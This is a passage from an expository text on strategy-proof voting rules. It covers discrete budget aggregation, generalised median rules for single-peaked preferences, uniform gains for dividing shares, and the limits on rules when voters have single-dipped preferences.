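Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, apply linked domains to budgets that can be divided only into whole units. Suppose a workshop has two sessions to divide among talks, posters and social activities. There are six possible outcomes: 200, 101, 110, 011, 020 and 002, where 101 means one session of talks and one of social activities. Each participant proposes a division, which may include fractions of a session, and prefers outcomes closer to that proposal. The distance between an outcome and a proposal is the sum of the absolute differences for the three activities.

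A participant who would like 1⅔ sessions of talks and ⅓ of a session of posters ranks 200 first and 110 second. If she would like 1⅓ and ⅔, she ranks 110 first and 200 second, so the two outcomes are connected. The same is true of any two outcomes that differ by moving a single session. In the order above, each outcome from the third onwards is one move away from at least two earlier ones, so the domain is linked.

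The distances can produce ties, which Aswal and colleagues did not allow. But their proof uses what a voter picks from his option set only when the set contains his first or second choice, so ties further down don't affect it. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues can therefore apply the theorem to participants with a unique first and second choice. They then show that whoever dictates for these preferences also dictates for all the others.

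With three or more activities, any strategy-proof rule that can select every whole-unit division must therefore have a dictator. The theorem as published also covers two activities and a budget of at least two units, but it is false in that case. The outcomes then lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, so choosing the median of three participants' favourite outcomes is strategy-proof and has no dictator. The proof that the domain is linked uses a third activity.

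If participants may propose only whole units, there are strategy-proof rules without a dictator for any number of activities. A participant who proposes 200 is then equally far from 110 and 101, so she has no unique second choice and the connections disappear. One family of rules takes, for each activity, the median of the participants' proposals and some extra votes that the rule adds. The extra votes start at zero and rise one unit at a time until the medians add up to the budget.

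We can also use these rules as a compromise when proposals contain fractions, by first rounding each proposal to a nearby whole-unit division. With m activities, a participant who lies can then bring the outcome closer to their true proposal by at most m units of distance, which matters little if the budget is large.

### When voters' preferences must conflict

All the domains so far allow voters to combine their reports freely. Campbell and Kelly's domain restricts the combinations to profiles where no outcome is better than another for every voter. Such profiles arise, for example, after a committee strikes out every option that all its members think worse than some other option. Campbell and Kelly came to this domain through rules under which any successful lie benefits everyone. Nobody can manipulate such a rule at these profiles, since no change of outcome would benefit everyone.

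According to Campbell and Kelly, every earlier proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem uses profiles outside this domain. The option-set proof, for example, relies on x winning when everyone ranks it first, but the domain excludes profiles in which everyone prefers x to another alternative. With two voters, the domain contains only pairs of exactly opposite rankings. Neither voter can change her report without leaving the domain, so every rule is strategy-proof. The theorem therefore needs at least three voters on this domain.

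The proof starts with three voters and three outcomes. Suppose the rule selects a at (abc, bca, cab), a profile where majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Then c can never win while voter 1 reports abc:

- Let voter 2 change his report from bca to cba. The outcome is still a, because a is last in bca and he would gain from any change.
- Let voter 3 change from cab to any other ranking. The outcome cannot become c, because c is first in cab and voter 3 would gain.
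- Let voter 2 change from cba to any ranking that keeps the profile in the domain. The outcome cannot become c, because c is first in cba.

The first two changes stay in the domain because abc and cba are opposites. A longer argument shows that c never wins when voter 1 prefers a to c. Twelve profiles have a majority cycle like this one, and the outcome at each limits the rule at other profiles in a similar way. Among rules that can select all three outcomes, only dictatorships satisfy all these limits.

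To go from three voters to four, we want to merge voters 3 and 4, as in Sen's proof. Voters in this domain can never all rank the same outcome first, so Campbell and Kelly need their separate range theorem to show that the merged rule can still select all three outcomes.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the rule selects only a or b when voters 3 and 4 report the same ranking. It then works through winning coalitions, as in the previous section. In one case, a wins if voters 1 and 2 both prefer it to b, but neither voter's preference is enough alone. Could the rule still select c at (cab, cab, bac, cab), where three of the four voters rank c first?

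| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cab | cab | bac | bac | a | Voters 1 and 2 both prefer a to b |
| cab | cba | bac | bac | b | Only voter 1 prefers a to b |
| cab | cba | bac | bca | b | Otherwise voter 4 would report bac to get b |
| cab | cab | bac | bca | a | If b, voter 4 would lie in the first row; if c, voter 2 would lie in the third |
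| cab | cab | bac | cab | not c | Otherwise voter 4 would lie in the fourth row to get c instead of a |

So c cannot win there. Campbell and Kelly show that if c can win anywhere, it can win at one of three kinds of profile. For each kind of profile, they consider three kinds of winning coalition, which gives nine cases like this one. They deal separately with the possibility that only one outcome remains.

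Once we know that merging voters preserves the range, the induction can continue. Merging voters 1 and 2 gives a rule with a dictator, and so does merging voters 3 and 4. The merged pair cannot be the dictator in both rules, because the outcome would then have to be both a and c when voters 1 and 2 report abc and voters 3 and 4 report cba. So in at least one of the merged rules, the dictator is an unmerged voter.

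She also dictates the original rule. When all the others report the exact reverse of her ranking, her favourite wins, although they all rank it last. If they then change their reports one at a time, the outcome stays the same, because anyone who changed it would gain by misreporting, which strategy-proofness rules out.

To increase the number of outcomes, Campbell and Kelly treat two of them as one by keeping them next to each other in every ranking. This restriction could also make an outcome unreachable, so they need a second range theorem for this step.

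## What happens when outcomes lie on a line and each voter has a peak?

If outcomes lie on a line and voters may report any single-peaked preference, a strategy-proof rule can reach many outcomes without having a dictator. The outcomes that a voter's report leaves open to the others must form an interval, but they no longer have to be either a single outcome or the whole range. The interval condition is enough to work out the rule's form.

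The examples use points from 0 to 10. An *interval* is a set that contains every available outcome between any two of its members. If only whole numbers are available, {3, 4, 5} is an interval and {3, 5} is not.

### Why option sets become intervals

In step 2 of the option-set proof, voter 1's report makes some outcome v unreachable. Voter 2 ranks v first, and the outcome depends on what he ranks second. On a line, this step works only if v lies between two reachable outcomes. Suppose voter 1 leaves voter 2 the interval from 2 to 5. If his peak is 7, he must like 5 better than anything else in the interval, so the rest of his preference makes no difference. But if she leaves him only the points 2 and 5, and his peak is 4, he may prefer either one, depending on how quickly the outcomes get worse for him on each side. Strategy-proofness excludes gaps between the outcomes she leaves him, but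 it allows outcomes beyond the ends to be unreachable.

Weymark proves this for any strategy-proof rule whose range is an interval. By fact 1, the range and all option sets must include their end points, as in the park-spending example. The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. **The option set that voter 1 leaves depends only on her top on the range.** Suppose two of her preferences have the same top x, and the others can reach y after the first but not after the second. Say that y lies above x. By fact 4, x is reachable both times, so after the second preference there is a reachable point z that is nearest to y on the side of x. Let all the others have their peak at y and prefer z to any reachable point beyond y. They get y after the first preference and z after the second. Since z is closer to x than y is, and on the same side, a voter 1 with the first preference would gain by reporting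 the second.
2. **This option set has no gaps.** Suppose voter 1 leaves the others 2 and 6 but nothing in between, although 4 is in the range. Her own top is reachable, so it is 2 or less, or 6 or more. Say it is 6 or more, which means that she prefers 6 to 2. Let all the others have their peak at 4. If they prefer 2 to 6, the outcome is 2, and if they prefer 6 to 2, it is 6. Their top is 4 both times, so by step 1, applied to the group, they leave voter 1 the same option set. It contains both 2 and 6, so she should get 6 or better both times, but she once gets 2.
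3. **The same holds for groups.** Once voter 1 has reported, the reduced rule for the others has an interval as its range. Step 2 then applies to voter 2 in that rule, then to voter 3, and so on.

Weymark credits the third step to a 1994 paper by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson. Step 1 also holds for a group whose members share a top, as in the earlier proof.

When voters could report any ranking, the other voters could rank y first and x second. A voter with a single-peaked preference cannot do this if there are other points between x and y, so step 1 uses z, the nearest reachable point, in place of x.

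The rule is therefore tops-only. A voter whose option set is the interval from a to b gets her best point in it, which is the median of a, b and her peak. How she compares points on opposite sides of her peak does not affect the outcome.

### Two voters and four numbers

Let f(p, q) be the outcome when voter 1's peak is p and voter 2's is q. Voter 1 gets the lower end of her interval by reporting 0 and the upper end by reporting 10, so

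f(p, q) = median of f(0, q), p and f(10, q).

Voter 2 faces an interval too, including when voter 1 reports 0 or 10. The two ends in this formula are therefore also medians:

f(0, q) = median of f(0, 0), q and f(0, 10)

f(10, q) = median of f(10, 0), q and f(10, 10).

The rule's choices at the four profiles where both voters report an extreme therefore determine the whole rule. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact for any number of voters, namely that a voter whose peak is below the outcome can report the lowest point without changing the outcome, and a voter whose peak is above it can likewise report the highest.

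Suppose the rule treats the two voters alike, so that f(0, 10) and f(10, 0) are equal. Let the outcome be 2 if both report 0, 5 if they report opposite extremes, and 8 if both report 10. Voter 2's peak then determines voter 1's interval as follows:

| Voter 2's peak | Voter 1's option set | Outcome if her peak is 3 | Outcome if her peak is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 4 | 5 |
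| 9 | 5 to 8 | 5 | 7 |

Each outcome in the table is the median of the two peaks and the fixed points 2, 5 and 8. With peaks at 3 and 1, for example, the outcome is the median of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which is 3.

We can also describe this rule with winning coalitions. For any point x, the rule makes a choice between two options, an outcome of at most x or an outcome above it. The median of five numbers is at most x when at least three of them are. If x is below 2, none of the fixed points is at most x, and the two peaks are not enough. From 2 up to 5, one fixed point is at most x, so both voters' peaks must also be at most x. From 5 up to 8, one voter's peak is enough, and from 8 onwards none is needed. In *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (2011), Weymark writes that Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti introduced this description in 1993.

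If the rule does not treat voters alike, a coalition's power can depend on which voters are in it. Suppose f(0, 0) is 2, f(0, 10) is 4, f(10, 0) is 7 and f(10, 10) is 8. Voter 1 gets her peak whenever it lies between 4 and 7, whatever voter 2 reports, but the outcome can be below 4 or above 7 only if both voters want it there. If we change f(0, 10) to 2 and f(10, 0) to 8, voter 1 can choose any outcome from 2 to 8 regardless of voter 2's report, so she is a dictator. Any four numbers give a strategy-proof rule as long as raising either voter's report from 0 to 10 never lowers the outcome.

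### Any number of voters

Hervé Moulin published the general theorem in 1980. With n voters, every strategy-proof rule that depends only on their peaks is determined by 2ⁿ numbers, one for each way of dividing the voters between the two extremes. If the rule treats voters alike, only the number of voters at each extreme matters, so n + 1 numbers are enough. The rule then selects the median of the n peaks and these n + 1 numbers. Kim Border and James Jordan interpreted the numbers as the peaks of "phantom" voters whose votes never change.

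Moulin assumed that the rule depends only on the voters' peaks. In a later article, Weymark instead assumed that the range is an interval and showed that the two assumptions are equivalent for strategy-proof rules. The proof adds one voter at a time, much as the formulas above add voter 2.

The range of a generalised median rule runs from its lowest fixed point to its highest. The rule takes the median of 2n + 1 numbers, the n reported peaks and the n + 1 fixed points, so at most n of them can lie above the outcome and at most n below it. The outcome cannot be below the lowest fixed point, because all n + 1 fixed points would then lie above it, and it cannot be above the highest for the same reason. Every x between the two is reached when all n voters report x as their peak. Those n reports and the lowest fixed point give at least n + 1 numbers that are x or less, and the same reports and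 the highest fixed point give at least n + 1 that are x or more, so the median is x.

With three voters, the four fixed points can produce very different rules:

| Fixed points | Outcome | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Always 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | The median peak | 0 to 10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | The lowest peak | 0 to 10 |
| 2, 2, 8, 8 | The median peak, or the nearer of 2 and 8 if it lies outside them | 2 to 8 |
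| 0, 3⅓, 6⅔, 10 | The average if all peaks are 0 or 10, and otherwise a median | 0 to 10 |

The last rule is as close as a strategy-proof rule can get to taking the average, which voters can manipulate. If one of the three voters reports 10 and the others report 0, the outcome is 3⅓, and if two report 10, it is 6⅔. Matching the average in these cases determines all the fixed points, so no other strategy-proof rule agrees with the average at the extremes. The two can differ at less extreme profiles. For example, with peaks at 3, 7 and 9, the average is 6⅓ and this rule selects 6⅔. Jennings and colleagues call the rule the "linear median" and show that it is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional.

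For these preferences, the range also determines whether a strategy-proof rule is efficient. If the rule can select every point from 0 to 10, its lowest and highest fixed points are 0 and 10. Removing both does not change the median and leaves n peaks and only n − 1 fixed points. The median therefore lies between the lowest and highest peak, where any change makes some voter worse off. If the range is only 2 to 8 and everyone's peak is 1, the outcome is 2, although they would all prefer 1. Weymark shows that a strategy-proof rule is efficient exactly when every available outcome is in its range, whether or not it treats voters alike.

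Groups cannot manipulate these rules either, although they could manipulate the flatmates' rule for the dog and the piano. Suppose the outcome is x and everyone in a group wants a higher one. Their peaks must all be above x, so none of them belongs to the coalition that keeps the outcome at x or below. Lying can only add members to that coalition, so it cannot raise the outcome. The same argument applies to a group that wants a lower outcome.

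A generalised median is also continuous. Jennings and colleagues show that if one voter moves her reported peak, the outcome moves no further than her peak does, and never in the opposite direction. This is because her option set is an interval, and the outcome is her peak when it lies inside the interval and the nearest end when it lies outside.

### Ranges with gaps

Suppose three voters choose between 3 and 7 by majority, but their peaks may be anywhere from 0 to 10. This rule is strategy-proof because it is a majority vote between only two outcomes, but it depends on more than the peaks. If all three peaks are at 5, the outcome can be either 3 or 7, depending on which of the two most voters prefer.

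The same happens with any gap. Suppose everyone's peak is at the same point inside it. By fact 2, the rule must select the lower end if everyone prefers it to the upper end, and the upper end if everyone prefers that. A strategy-proof rule therefore depends only on peaks if and only if its range is an interval. A gap matters only because someone's peak could be inside it. If 3 and 7 were the only available outcomes, nobody could have a peak at 5, and {3, 7} would count as an interval.

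The argument also requires that two voters with the same peak can disagree about which end of the gap is better. They can't if every voter prefers whichever of two points is closer to their peak. The majority rule then depends only on peaks, except that it needs a way to handle voters whose peak is exactly 5. Jordi Massó and Inés Moreno de Barreda found all the strategy-proof rules for these distance-based preferences on a closed interval. Weymark reports that these rules are Moulin's rules and versions of them with certain kinds of jumps.

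When voters may report any single-peaked preference, Barberà and Jackson deal with gaps in the range by using each voter's top on the range, the reachable outcome she likes best, instead of her peak. If the range has a gap between 3 and 7, a voter whose peak is 5 and who prefers 3 to 7 has her top on the range at 3. Removing the unreachable points from the line closes the gaps and leaves each voter's preference over the remaining points single-peaked. The earlier proof then applies, so the rule is a generalised median of the voters' tops on the range. If a voter's peak lies inside a gap, the only extra information the rule needs is which end of the gap she prefers.

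A voter may also be indifferent between the two ends. She then has two tops on the range, but never more, because she cannot be indifferent between points on the same side of her peak. Barberà and Jackson add a tie-breaking rule that picks one of the two before the median is computed. The choice may depend on the other voters' reports, so it must not give them a reason to lie. Weymark points out that Barberà and Jackson state the property a tie-breaking rule must have but don't say how to construct one.

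Dolors Berga used a similar method in 1998 for voters who may have an interval of best points. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) describes it in two stages. A tie-breaking function first picks one point from each voter's interval, in a way that no other voter can exploit. One of Moulin's rules then selects the outcome from these points.

When the range has a gap, an indifferent voter can help others by misreporting, as in a majority vote between two outcomes. If one voter prefers 3, another prefers 7 and ties go to 3, a third voter who is indifferent between the two can make 7 win by claiming to prefer it.

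Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, call a rule *non-bossy* if a voter can never, by changing her report, replace the outcome with a different one that is exactly as good for her by the preference she first reported. The older definition, for private goods, rules out a person changing what others receive without changing what she receives herself. That cannot happen with a public good because everyone receives the same thing.

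Berga and Moreno prove that a strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences is non-bossy if and only if its range is an interval. One direction follows from the option sets. Suppose the range is an interval, and a voter can change the outcome from x to a different point y that she likes equally well. Her peak must then lie between x and y. Her option set is an interval containing both points, so it also contains her peak. But then reporting honestly would have given her that peak instead of x.

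For the other direction, suppose the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, and its range has a gap between x and y. Let W be a preference that peaks inside the gap and ranks x and y equally.

- Start with a profile where everyone's top on the range is x, so that x wins. Let the voters switch to W one at a time.
- After each switch, the outcome must be x or y. These are the best reachable points under W, and the voter who switched could still get x by going back to her old report.
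- It cannot be y, because a voter who truly has preference W could then change the outcome from y to x without gaining or losing. So x still wins when everyone reports W.
- If we start with a profile where everyone's top on the range is y, the same argument shows that y wins when everyone reports W. The rule cannot select both.

When the range has a gap, the outcome can depend on exactly where an indifferent voter's peak lies. In another of Berga and Moreno's examples, an odd number of voters choose between two points by majority. If they are all indifferent, the rule selects the lower point when most peaks are at or below the midpoint, and the upper one otherwise. Suppose the points are 3 and 7 and three indifferent voters have peaks at 4, 5 and 6. The outcome is 3, but the first voter can change it to 7 by reporting a peak at 6 while still reporting that she is indifferent between 3 and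 7.

This rule is strategy-proof, but it violates monotonicity, the property behind several proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. The first voter's new report ranks 3 as high relative to 7 as her old one did, yet 3 no longer wins. Berga and Moreno show that a strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences is monotonic exactly when no voter can change the outcome by switching between two reports that both rank the old and new outcomes equally. The simple majority rule between 3 and 7 meets this condition despite the gap in its range, because the third voter had to report preferring 7 to change the outcome.

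The link between non-bossiness and intervals no longer holds if voters can have several best points, because only constant rules are then non-bossy. A voter who could change the outcome from x to y could also report that every point is equally good. According to that report, she would be indifferent between its outcome, x and y, so a non-bossy rule would have to select both x and y in response to it, which is impossible.

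### Dividing a fixed total

Interval arguments can also help when people receive different shares. Suppose several people divide a fixed total, and each cares only about her own share and has a single-peaked preference over it. An outcome is then a list of shares, but the shares one person can obtain still lie on a line. Weymark's proof does not cover such cases.

*Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen 2026) studies such problems when the limits on shares treat everyone alike. In one example, four partners divide 100 shares in a company, and no two of them may hold more than 66 together. They would like 10, 15, 35 and 40 shares. These add up to 100, but the last two partners would hold 75 between them.

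The *uniform gains* rule, which Moulin introduced in 2017, starts from an equal division and moves everyone towards their peak, but never past it. It makes the smallest movement as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The four partners start with 25 shares each. The last two can gain only 16 between them before they reach the limit, so each partner moves by 8, ending with 17, 17, 33 and 33.

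We can find the first partner's option set by trying extreme reports. If she reports that she always wants fewer shares, she still gets 17. If she reports that she always wants more, only the second partner is willing to give up shares. He gives up 10, which the other three divide equally, so she gets 28⅓. Her share is the median of 17, 28⅓ and her peak, just as when voters choose one common outcome on a line. Since her peak is 10, she gets 17.

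Moulin showed that, under some conditions on the possible divisions, uniform gains is the only continuous rule that is efficient, treats people alike and cannot be manipulated by groups. He asked whether it would be enough to rule out manipulation by individuals. This question is harder because strategy-proofness restricts only the share of the person who changes her report, so her lie could leave her own share the same and still change how the rest is divided.

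Chen gives two answers. The first is for any number of people and assumes that, with the others' reports fixed, a person's share depends only on her own peak. Under this assumption, uniform gains is the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats people alike. The proof begins with profiles where everyone reports one of the two extremes. People with the same report get the same share, and efficiency and the fixed total determine its size. The proof then replaces the extreme reports with other preferences one at a time. The median formula gives the shares of the people whose reports were replaced, and efficiency and the total determine the rest.

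The second answer drops the assumption about peaks and covers two to six people when the set of possible divisions is closed, bounded and *convex*, meaning any mixture of two possible divisions is also possible. Without the assumption, a person's share may depend on how she compares amounts on either side of her peak, so her set of attainable shares might have gaps. Chen therefore works directly with this set. The person can get its lowest or highest point by reporting that she always wants less or always wants more. If her peak is outside these two points, she gets the nearer one. If it is between them, it might fall in a gap, and strategy-proofness alone does not determine her share.

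Efficiency solves this problem. Suppose each person's lowest and highest attainable shares are the same under another rule as under uniform gains. Anyone whose peak lies outside the range between those shares then gets the same share under both rules. Uniform gains gives everyone else their peak. If the other rule gave any of them a different share, switching to uniform gains would make that person better off and nobody worse off, so the other rule would not be efficient.

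Most of the proof shows that the lowest and highest shares are equal. Chen proves this by induction on the number of people who report something other than an extreme. For up to four people, the induction works from the extreme profiles alone. For five or six, it also needs separate arguments for certain profiles, such as the six-person profile where two people report the low extreme, two the high extreme and two something else. For seven or more people, it is still unknown whether the assumption about peaks is necessary.

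## Why does the range shrink when each voter has a worst point?

Suppose a landfill, instead of a fire station, has to go at one of the kilometre posts 0 to 10 along a road. Each voter wants it far from one point, perhaps her home or her children's school. Such a preference is *single-dipped*, meaning that it has one worst point, the *dip*, and rises with distance from it on either side. A voter whose dip is at 4 prefers 3 to 4 and 6 to 5, but may rank 2 and 6 either way.

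Single-dipped preferences look like single-peaked preferences turned upside down, but they allow very different strategy-proof rules. When preferences are single-peaked, a strategy-proof rule without a dictator can place the fire station at any of the eleven posts. If voters may report any single-dipped preference, every strategy-proof rule is limited to at most two possible posts for the landfill. All preferences in this section are strict.

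### What one voter or one group can do

Given three points on a line, a single-dipped voter never likes the middle one best. If her dip is at or above the middle point, she prefers the lowest point to it, and otherwise she prefers the highest. If a rule let her choose among three or more outcomes, some report would produce an outcome that lies between two others. If that report were true, she would gain by submitting a different one that produces an outer point, so the rule would not be strategy-proof. Under a strategy-proof rule, a single voter's option set therefore contains at most two outcomes.

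Together, several voters may reach more than two outcomes, because each voter's report can change which two another voter can choose between. Working out how many is easier because groups, like single voters, cannot manipulate a strategy-proof rule in this setting. *Strategy-proof location of public bads in a two-country model* (Lahiri, Peters and Storcken, 2015) credits this result to Wim Peremans and Ton Storcken, who proved it in 1999 for any set of single-dipped preferences.

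To see why, suppose every member of a group prefers y to the honest outcome x, and their joint lie produces y. Say y lies above x. For each member, the points worse than y form an unbroken stretch just below y, and x is in it. Let the members switch to their false reports one at a time, in order from the shortest stretch to the longest. Because the rule is strategy-proof, the first switch cannot give that member anything better than x, so the outcome stays in her stretch. It is then also in the next member's stretch, which is at least as long, so the next switch keeps it there for the same reason, and so on. After the last switch, the outcome is still worse than y for the last member, so the joint lie cannot produce y.

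### At most two outcomes

Suppose voters may report any single-dipped preference, and a strategy-proof rule can select an outcome v, some lower outcome and some higher one. Take a profile at which v wins. Voters whose worst point is at or below v form the upper group, since they prefer every higher point to v. The others form the lower group and prefer every lower point to v.

1. Let everyone in the upper group report a dip at 0, so that higher is always better, and everyone in the lower group a dip at 10. Everything they ranked below v is still below it, so v still wins by monotonicity.
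2. Now let the upper group report a dip at v instead, with every point above v ranked over every point below it. The outcome cannot be above v, because the group with its preferences from step 1 would have gained by lying. It cannot be v, because everyone now prefers the lower outcome and could jointly obtain it. So it is below v.
3. Return to step 1 and let only the lower group change, to a dip at v with every point below v ranked over every point above it. By the same reasoning, the outcome is above v.
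4. Let both groups make these changes. The lower group could get an outcome below v by reporting a dip at 10, as in step 2, and it prefers all such outcomes to all others, so the outcome must be below v. But the upper group could get one above v by reporting a dip at 0, so the outcome must also be above v.

This contradiction means that no reachable outcome can lie between two others.

In the remaining rules, the designer picks two posts as the possible outcomes, and winning coalitions decide between them. The two posts need not be the ends of the road, but other choices are inefficient. Suppose the rule can select only 3 and 7 and everyone's dip is at 5. If it selects 3, everyone would rather have the landfill at 0, and if it selects 7, everyone would rather have it at 10. If the two posts are 0 and 10, no other point can be better for everyone, because at least one voter prefers the winning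 end to the other end, which makes it her favourite point on the whole road.

No rule can be efficient in this way on a road without ends. Even there, *Efficient and strategy-proof social choice when preferences are single-dipped* (Manjunath, 2014) shows that the range of every strategy-proof rule has a lowest and a highest outcome. As in the park-spending example, this is because a voter who always prefers higher points must have a best point among those the rule can reach.

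### Fewer preferences, more outcomes

The proof needs voters who can report a dip at v and rank the two sides either way. If they can't, a strategy-proof rule may reach more than two outcomes. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) cites Peremans and Storcken's work for a general limit of 2ⁿ outcomes in the range, given n voters and any set of single-dipped preferences.

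This limit follows from the result about groups. For each outcome x in the range, take one profile that produces it. Mark a voter "up" if her dip in that profile is at or below x, so she prefers everything above x to x. Mark her "down" if her dip is above x, so she prefers everything below x to x. Suppose two outcomes x and y, with x below y, have the same list of marks. Starting from x's profile, let the "up" voters switch to their reports in y's profile, and call the new outcome z. They would gain if z were above x, so z is at most x. The same profile results if we start from y's profile and the "down" voters switch to their reports in x's profile. They would gain if z were below y, so z is at least y, which is impossible because x is below y. Each outcome therefore has its own list of marks, and since n voters have only 2ⁿ possible lists, the range has at most 2ⁿ outcomes.

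Some domains reach the limit. Suppose everyone lives in one of two towns at the ends of the road, so every dip is at 0 or 10. With three voters, a rule can start with the landfill at 0 and add 4 kilometres if voter 1 reports a dip at 0, 2 if voter 2 does, and 1 if voter 3 does. This rule can reach all eight posts from 0 to 7. Nobody gains by lying, because each voter wants the landfill as far from her own town as possible, and an honest report puts it farther away than a lie would. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove more generally that when voters have only these two opposite preferences, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when changing a report from "lower is better" to "higher is better" never lowers the outcome. If the rule treats the voters alike, only the number of voters from each town matters, so n voters can reach at most n + 1 outcomes.

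Allowing more preferences can therefore raise the largest possible range and then lower it again. An example with two voters and three possible sites, at 1, 3 and 4, shows this. There are four single-dipped rankings of the sites, written from best to worst, so 143 means that 1 is best and 3 is worst.

| Rankings both voters may report | Largest range of a strategy-proof rule |
|---|---|
| 134 | 1 |
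| 134, 431 | 3 |
| 134, 431, 143 | 3 |
| 134, 431, 143, 413 | 2 |

In the second row, the rule can select 1 if both voters report 134, 4 if both report 431, and 3 if they disagree.

The third row uses a rule from Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024), in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*. If voter 2 ranks 1 first, the outcome is 1. If he reports 431, voter 1 chooses between 3 and 4. Voter 2 has no reason to lie, since he either gets his favourite site or avoids his worst. Neither does voter 1, since she only chooses between two sites. In the original example voter 1 has a peak, but the rule also works if she has a dip.

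The problem arises when voter 2 has the fourth ranking, 413. If the rule treats it like 431, he gets his worst site whenever voter 1 prefers 3 to 4, and he would do better to report 143. If the rule treats it like 143, he gets 1 even when voter 1 would have chosen 4, and in that case he would do better to report 431. The rule could instead give him 4 when voter 1 prefers 4 to 3, and 1 otherwise. But then, if voter 1's ranking is 143, the outcome is 4, and voter 1 can change it to 1 by reporting 134.

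The size of the largest possible range can depend on where voters may live. Suppose three sites lie at 1, 3 and 4 kilometres along a line, and voters prefer sites farther from home. If every voter lives at one of the sites, the possible rankings, from best to worst, are 431, 143 and 134, and the largest range has three sites. Someone who lives at 2.2 is 1.2 kilometres from site 1, 0.8 from site 3 and 1.8 from site 4, so her ranking is 413. If voters may also live there, the largest range falls to two.

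### In the plane and across a border

Öztürk, Peters and Storcken (2012), in *On the location of public bads*, note that Barberà, Berga and Moreno tightened the bounds on the range for particular classes of single-dipped preferences on the line. The 2012 paper studies the plane, where a facility must be placed in a convex polygon and each voter wants it as far as possible from their dip.

The possible rules depend on the region's *single-best* points. Each is the only farthest point from some place in the region, and is always a corner. In a triangle with three acute angles, every corner is single-best, and a voter can have any of the six rankings of the corners, depending on where their dip is, so any strategy-proof and efficient rule has a dictator. If one angle is obtuse, the corner at that angle is never the farthest point from anywhere in the triangle, so only two single-best points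 remain and a committee can vote between them. Öztürk and colleagues prove that a strategy-proof and efficient rule must have a dictator unless the region has exactly two single-best points, or exactly four that form a rectangle.

A rule can also reach more than two outcomes when a border divides the possible locations. Lahiri and colleagues imagine the Netherlands and Germany each placing one windmill park on their shared coastline, with every resident caring only about the distance to the nearer park. Besides strategy-proofness, they require that the choice be efficient for each country's residents, that voters be unable to change the outcome without affecting themselves, and that ties go to the far ends. Each park then ends up either at the border or at the far end of its own country, which leaves at most four outcomes.

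### Voters with peaks and voters with dips

Some people want a dog park near their home, and others want it far away. Achuthankutty and Roy found that when outcomes lie on a line and every voter may report either a peak or a dip, a strategy-proof rule that can select every site has a dictator. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues assume that the town knows which voters have peaks, such as the dog owners, but not where any peak or dip lies.

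Once the owners have reported, the reduced rule for the other voters is strategy-proof on the full single-dipped domain, so it can reach at most two sites. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show that these sites depend only on the owners' tops on the range, and that if there are two, they are neighbours in the range. This first step works like a generalised median on a line with extra positions. Where two neighbouring sites have a gap between them, the line can include a position there that means "leave these two open".

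Suppose the park can go anywhere from 1 to 2, or at 3 or 4, and there are three owners and three other voters. The rule goes through the positions from the low end and stops at the first one that has enough owners' tops at or below it. A point from 1 to 2 needs two such tops, the pair {2, 3} and the site 3 each need one, and the pair {3, 4} needs none.

| Owners' tops | After the first step | Who decides the rest |
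|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5 and 4 | 1.5 | Nobody |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 2 or 3 | Majority of the other voters |
| 3, 4 and 4 | 3 | Nobody |
| 4, 4 and 4 | 3 or 4 | Majority of the other voters |

In the table's version, the other voters decide alone. In the published version, the lower site of either pair also needs the support of one owner. When all three tops are at 4, no owner supports 3, so 4 always wins.

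The second step may also depend on the peaks. When 2 and 3 remain open, exactly one owner prefers 2. The rule could require two of the other three voters to support 2 if that is the first owner, and all three if it is the second owner.

Voters with dips therefore have much less power than voters with peaks. They can move the outcome only from one site to its neighbour. An interval has no neighbouring sites, so if the range is an interval, these voters have no influence. Groups cannot manipulate these rules either. The rules reduce to two-outcome voting or a constant rule if nobody has a peak, and to generalised medians if nobody has a dip.

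The two open sites must be neighbours only if the other voters may report every single-dipped preference. In the earlier rule for the sites 1, 3 and 4, for example, nobody with a dip may report 413. When voter 1's peak is at 4, voter 2 chooses between 1 and 4, which are not neighbours because 3 lies between them and is in the range.

Efficiency restricts the range further. Every strategy-proof rule that can reach all available sites is efficient. A strategy-proof rule with a smaller range can be efficient only if that range is the two end sites and either no voter has a peak or the first step always leaves both ends open. An efficient rule need not have a dictator, even with one voter of each kind and the sites 1, 2 and 3. For example, the rule can select the peak of the voter who has one if it is at 1 or 2, and let the other voter choose between 2 and 3 if it is at 3. But the economist William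 Thomson showed that if the peak and the dip are at the same publicly known place, an efficient, strategy-proof rule for two such voters must have a dictator.

### When the outcome is a set

Suppose the landfill needs two adjacent plots out of four, so the possible outcomes are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Voters have single-dipped preferences over individual plots. To extend these to pairs, Basu Mallik and colleagues use *responsive* preferences, under which replacing one plot in a set with a better one improves the set. A voter then compares {1, 2} with {2, 3} by comparing plots 1 and 3, and {2, 3} with {3, 4} by comparing plots 2 and 4.

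The interval {2, 3} cannot be better than both {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If it were, plot 3 would beat plot 1, and plot 2 would beat plot 4. Since a middle plot never beats both outer ones, plot 4 would then beat plot 3, and plot 1 would beat plot 2. But then 3 beats 1, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 4 and 4 beats 3, which is a cycle. So preferences over the intervals are also single-dipped, and the same is true for longer lines and intervals.

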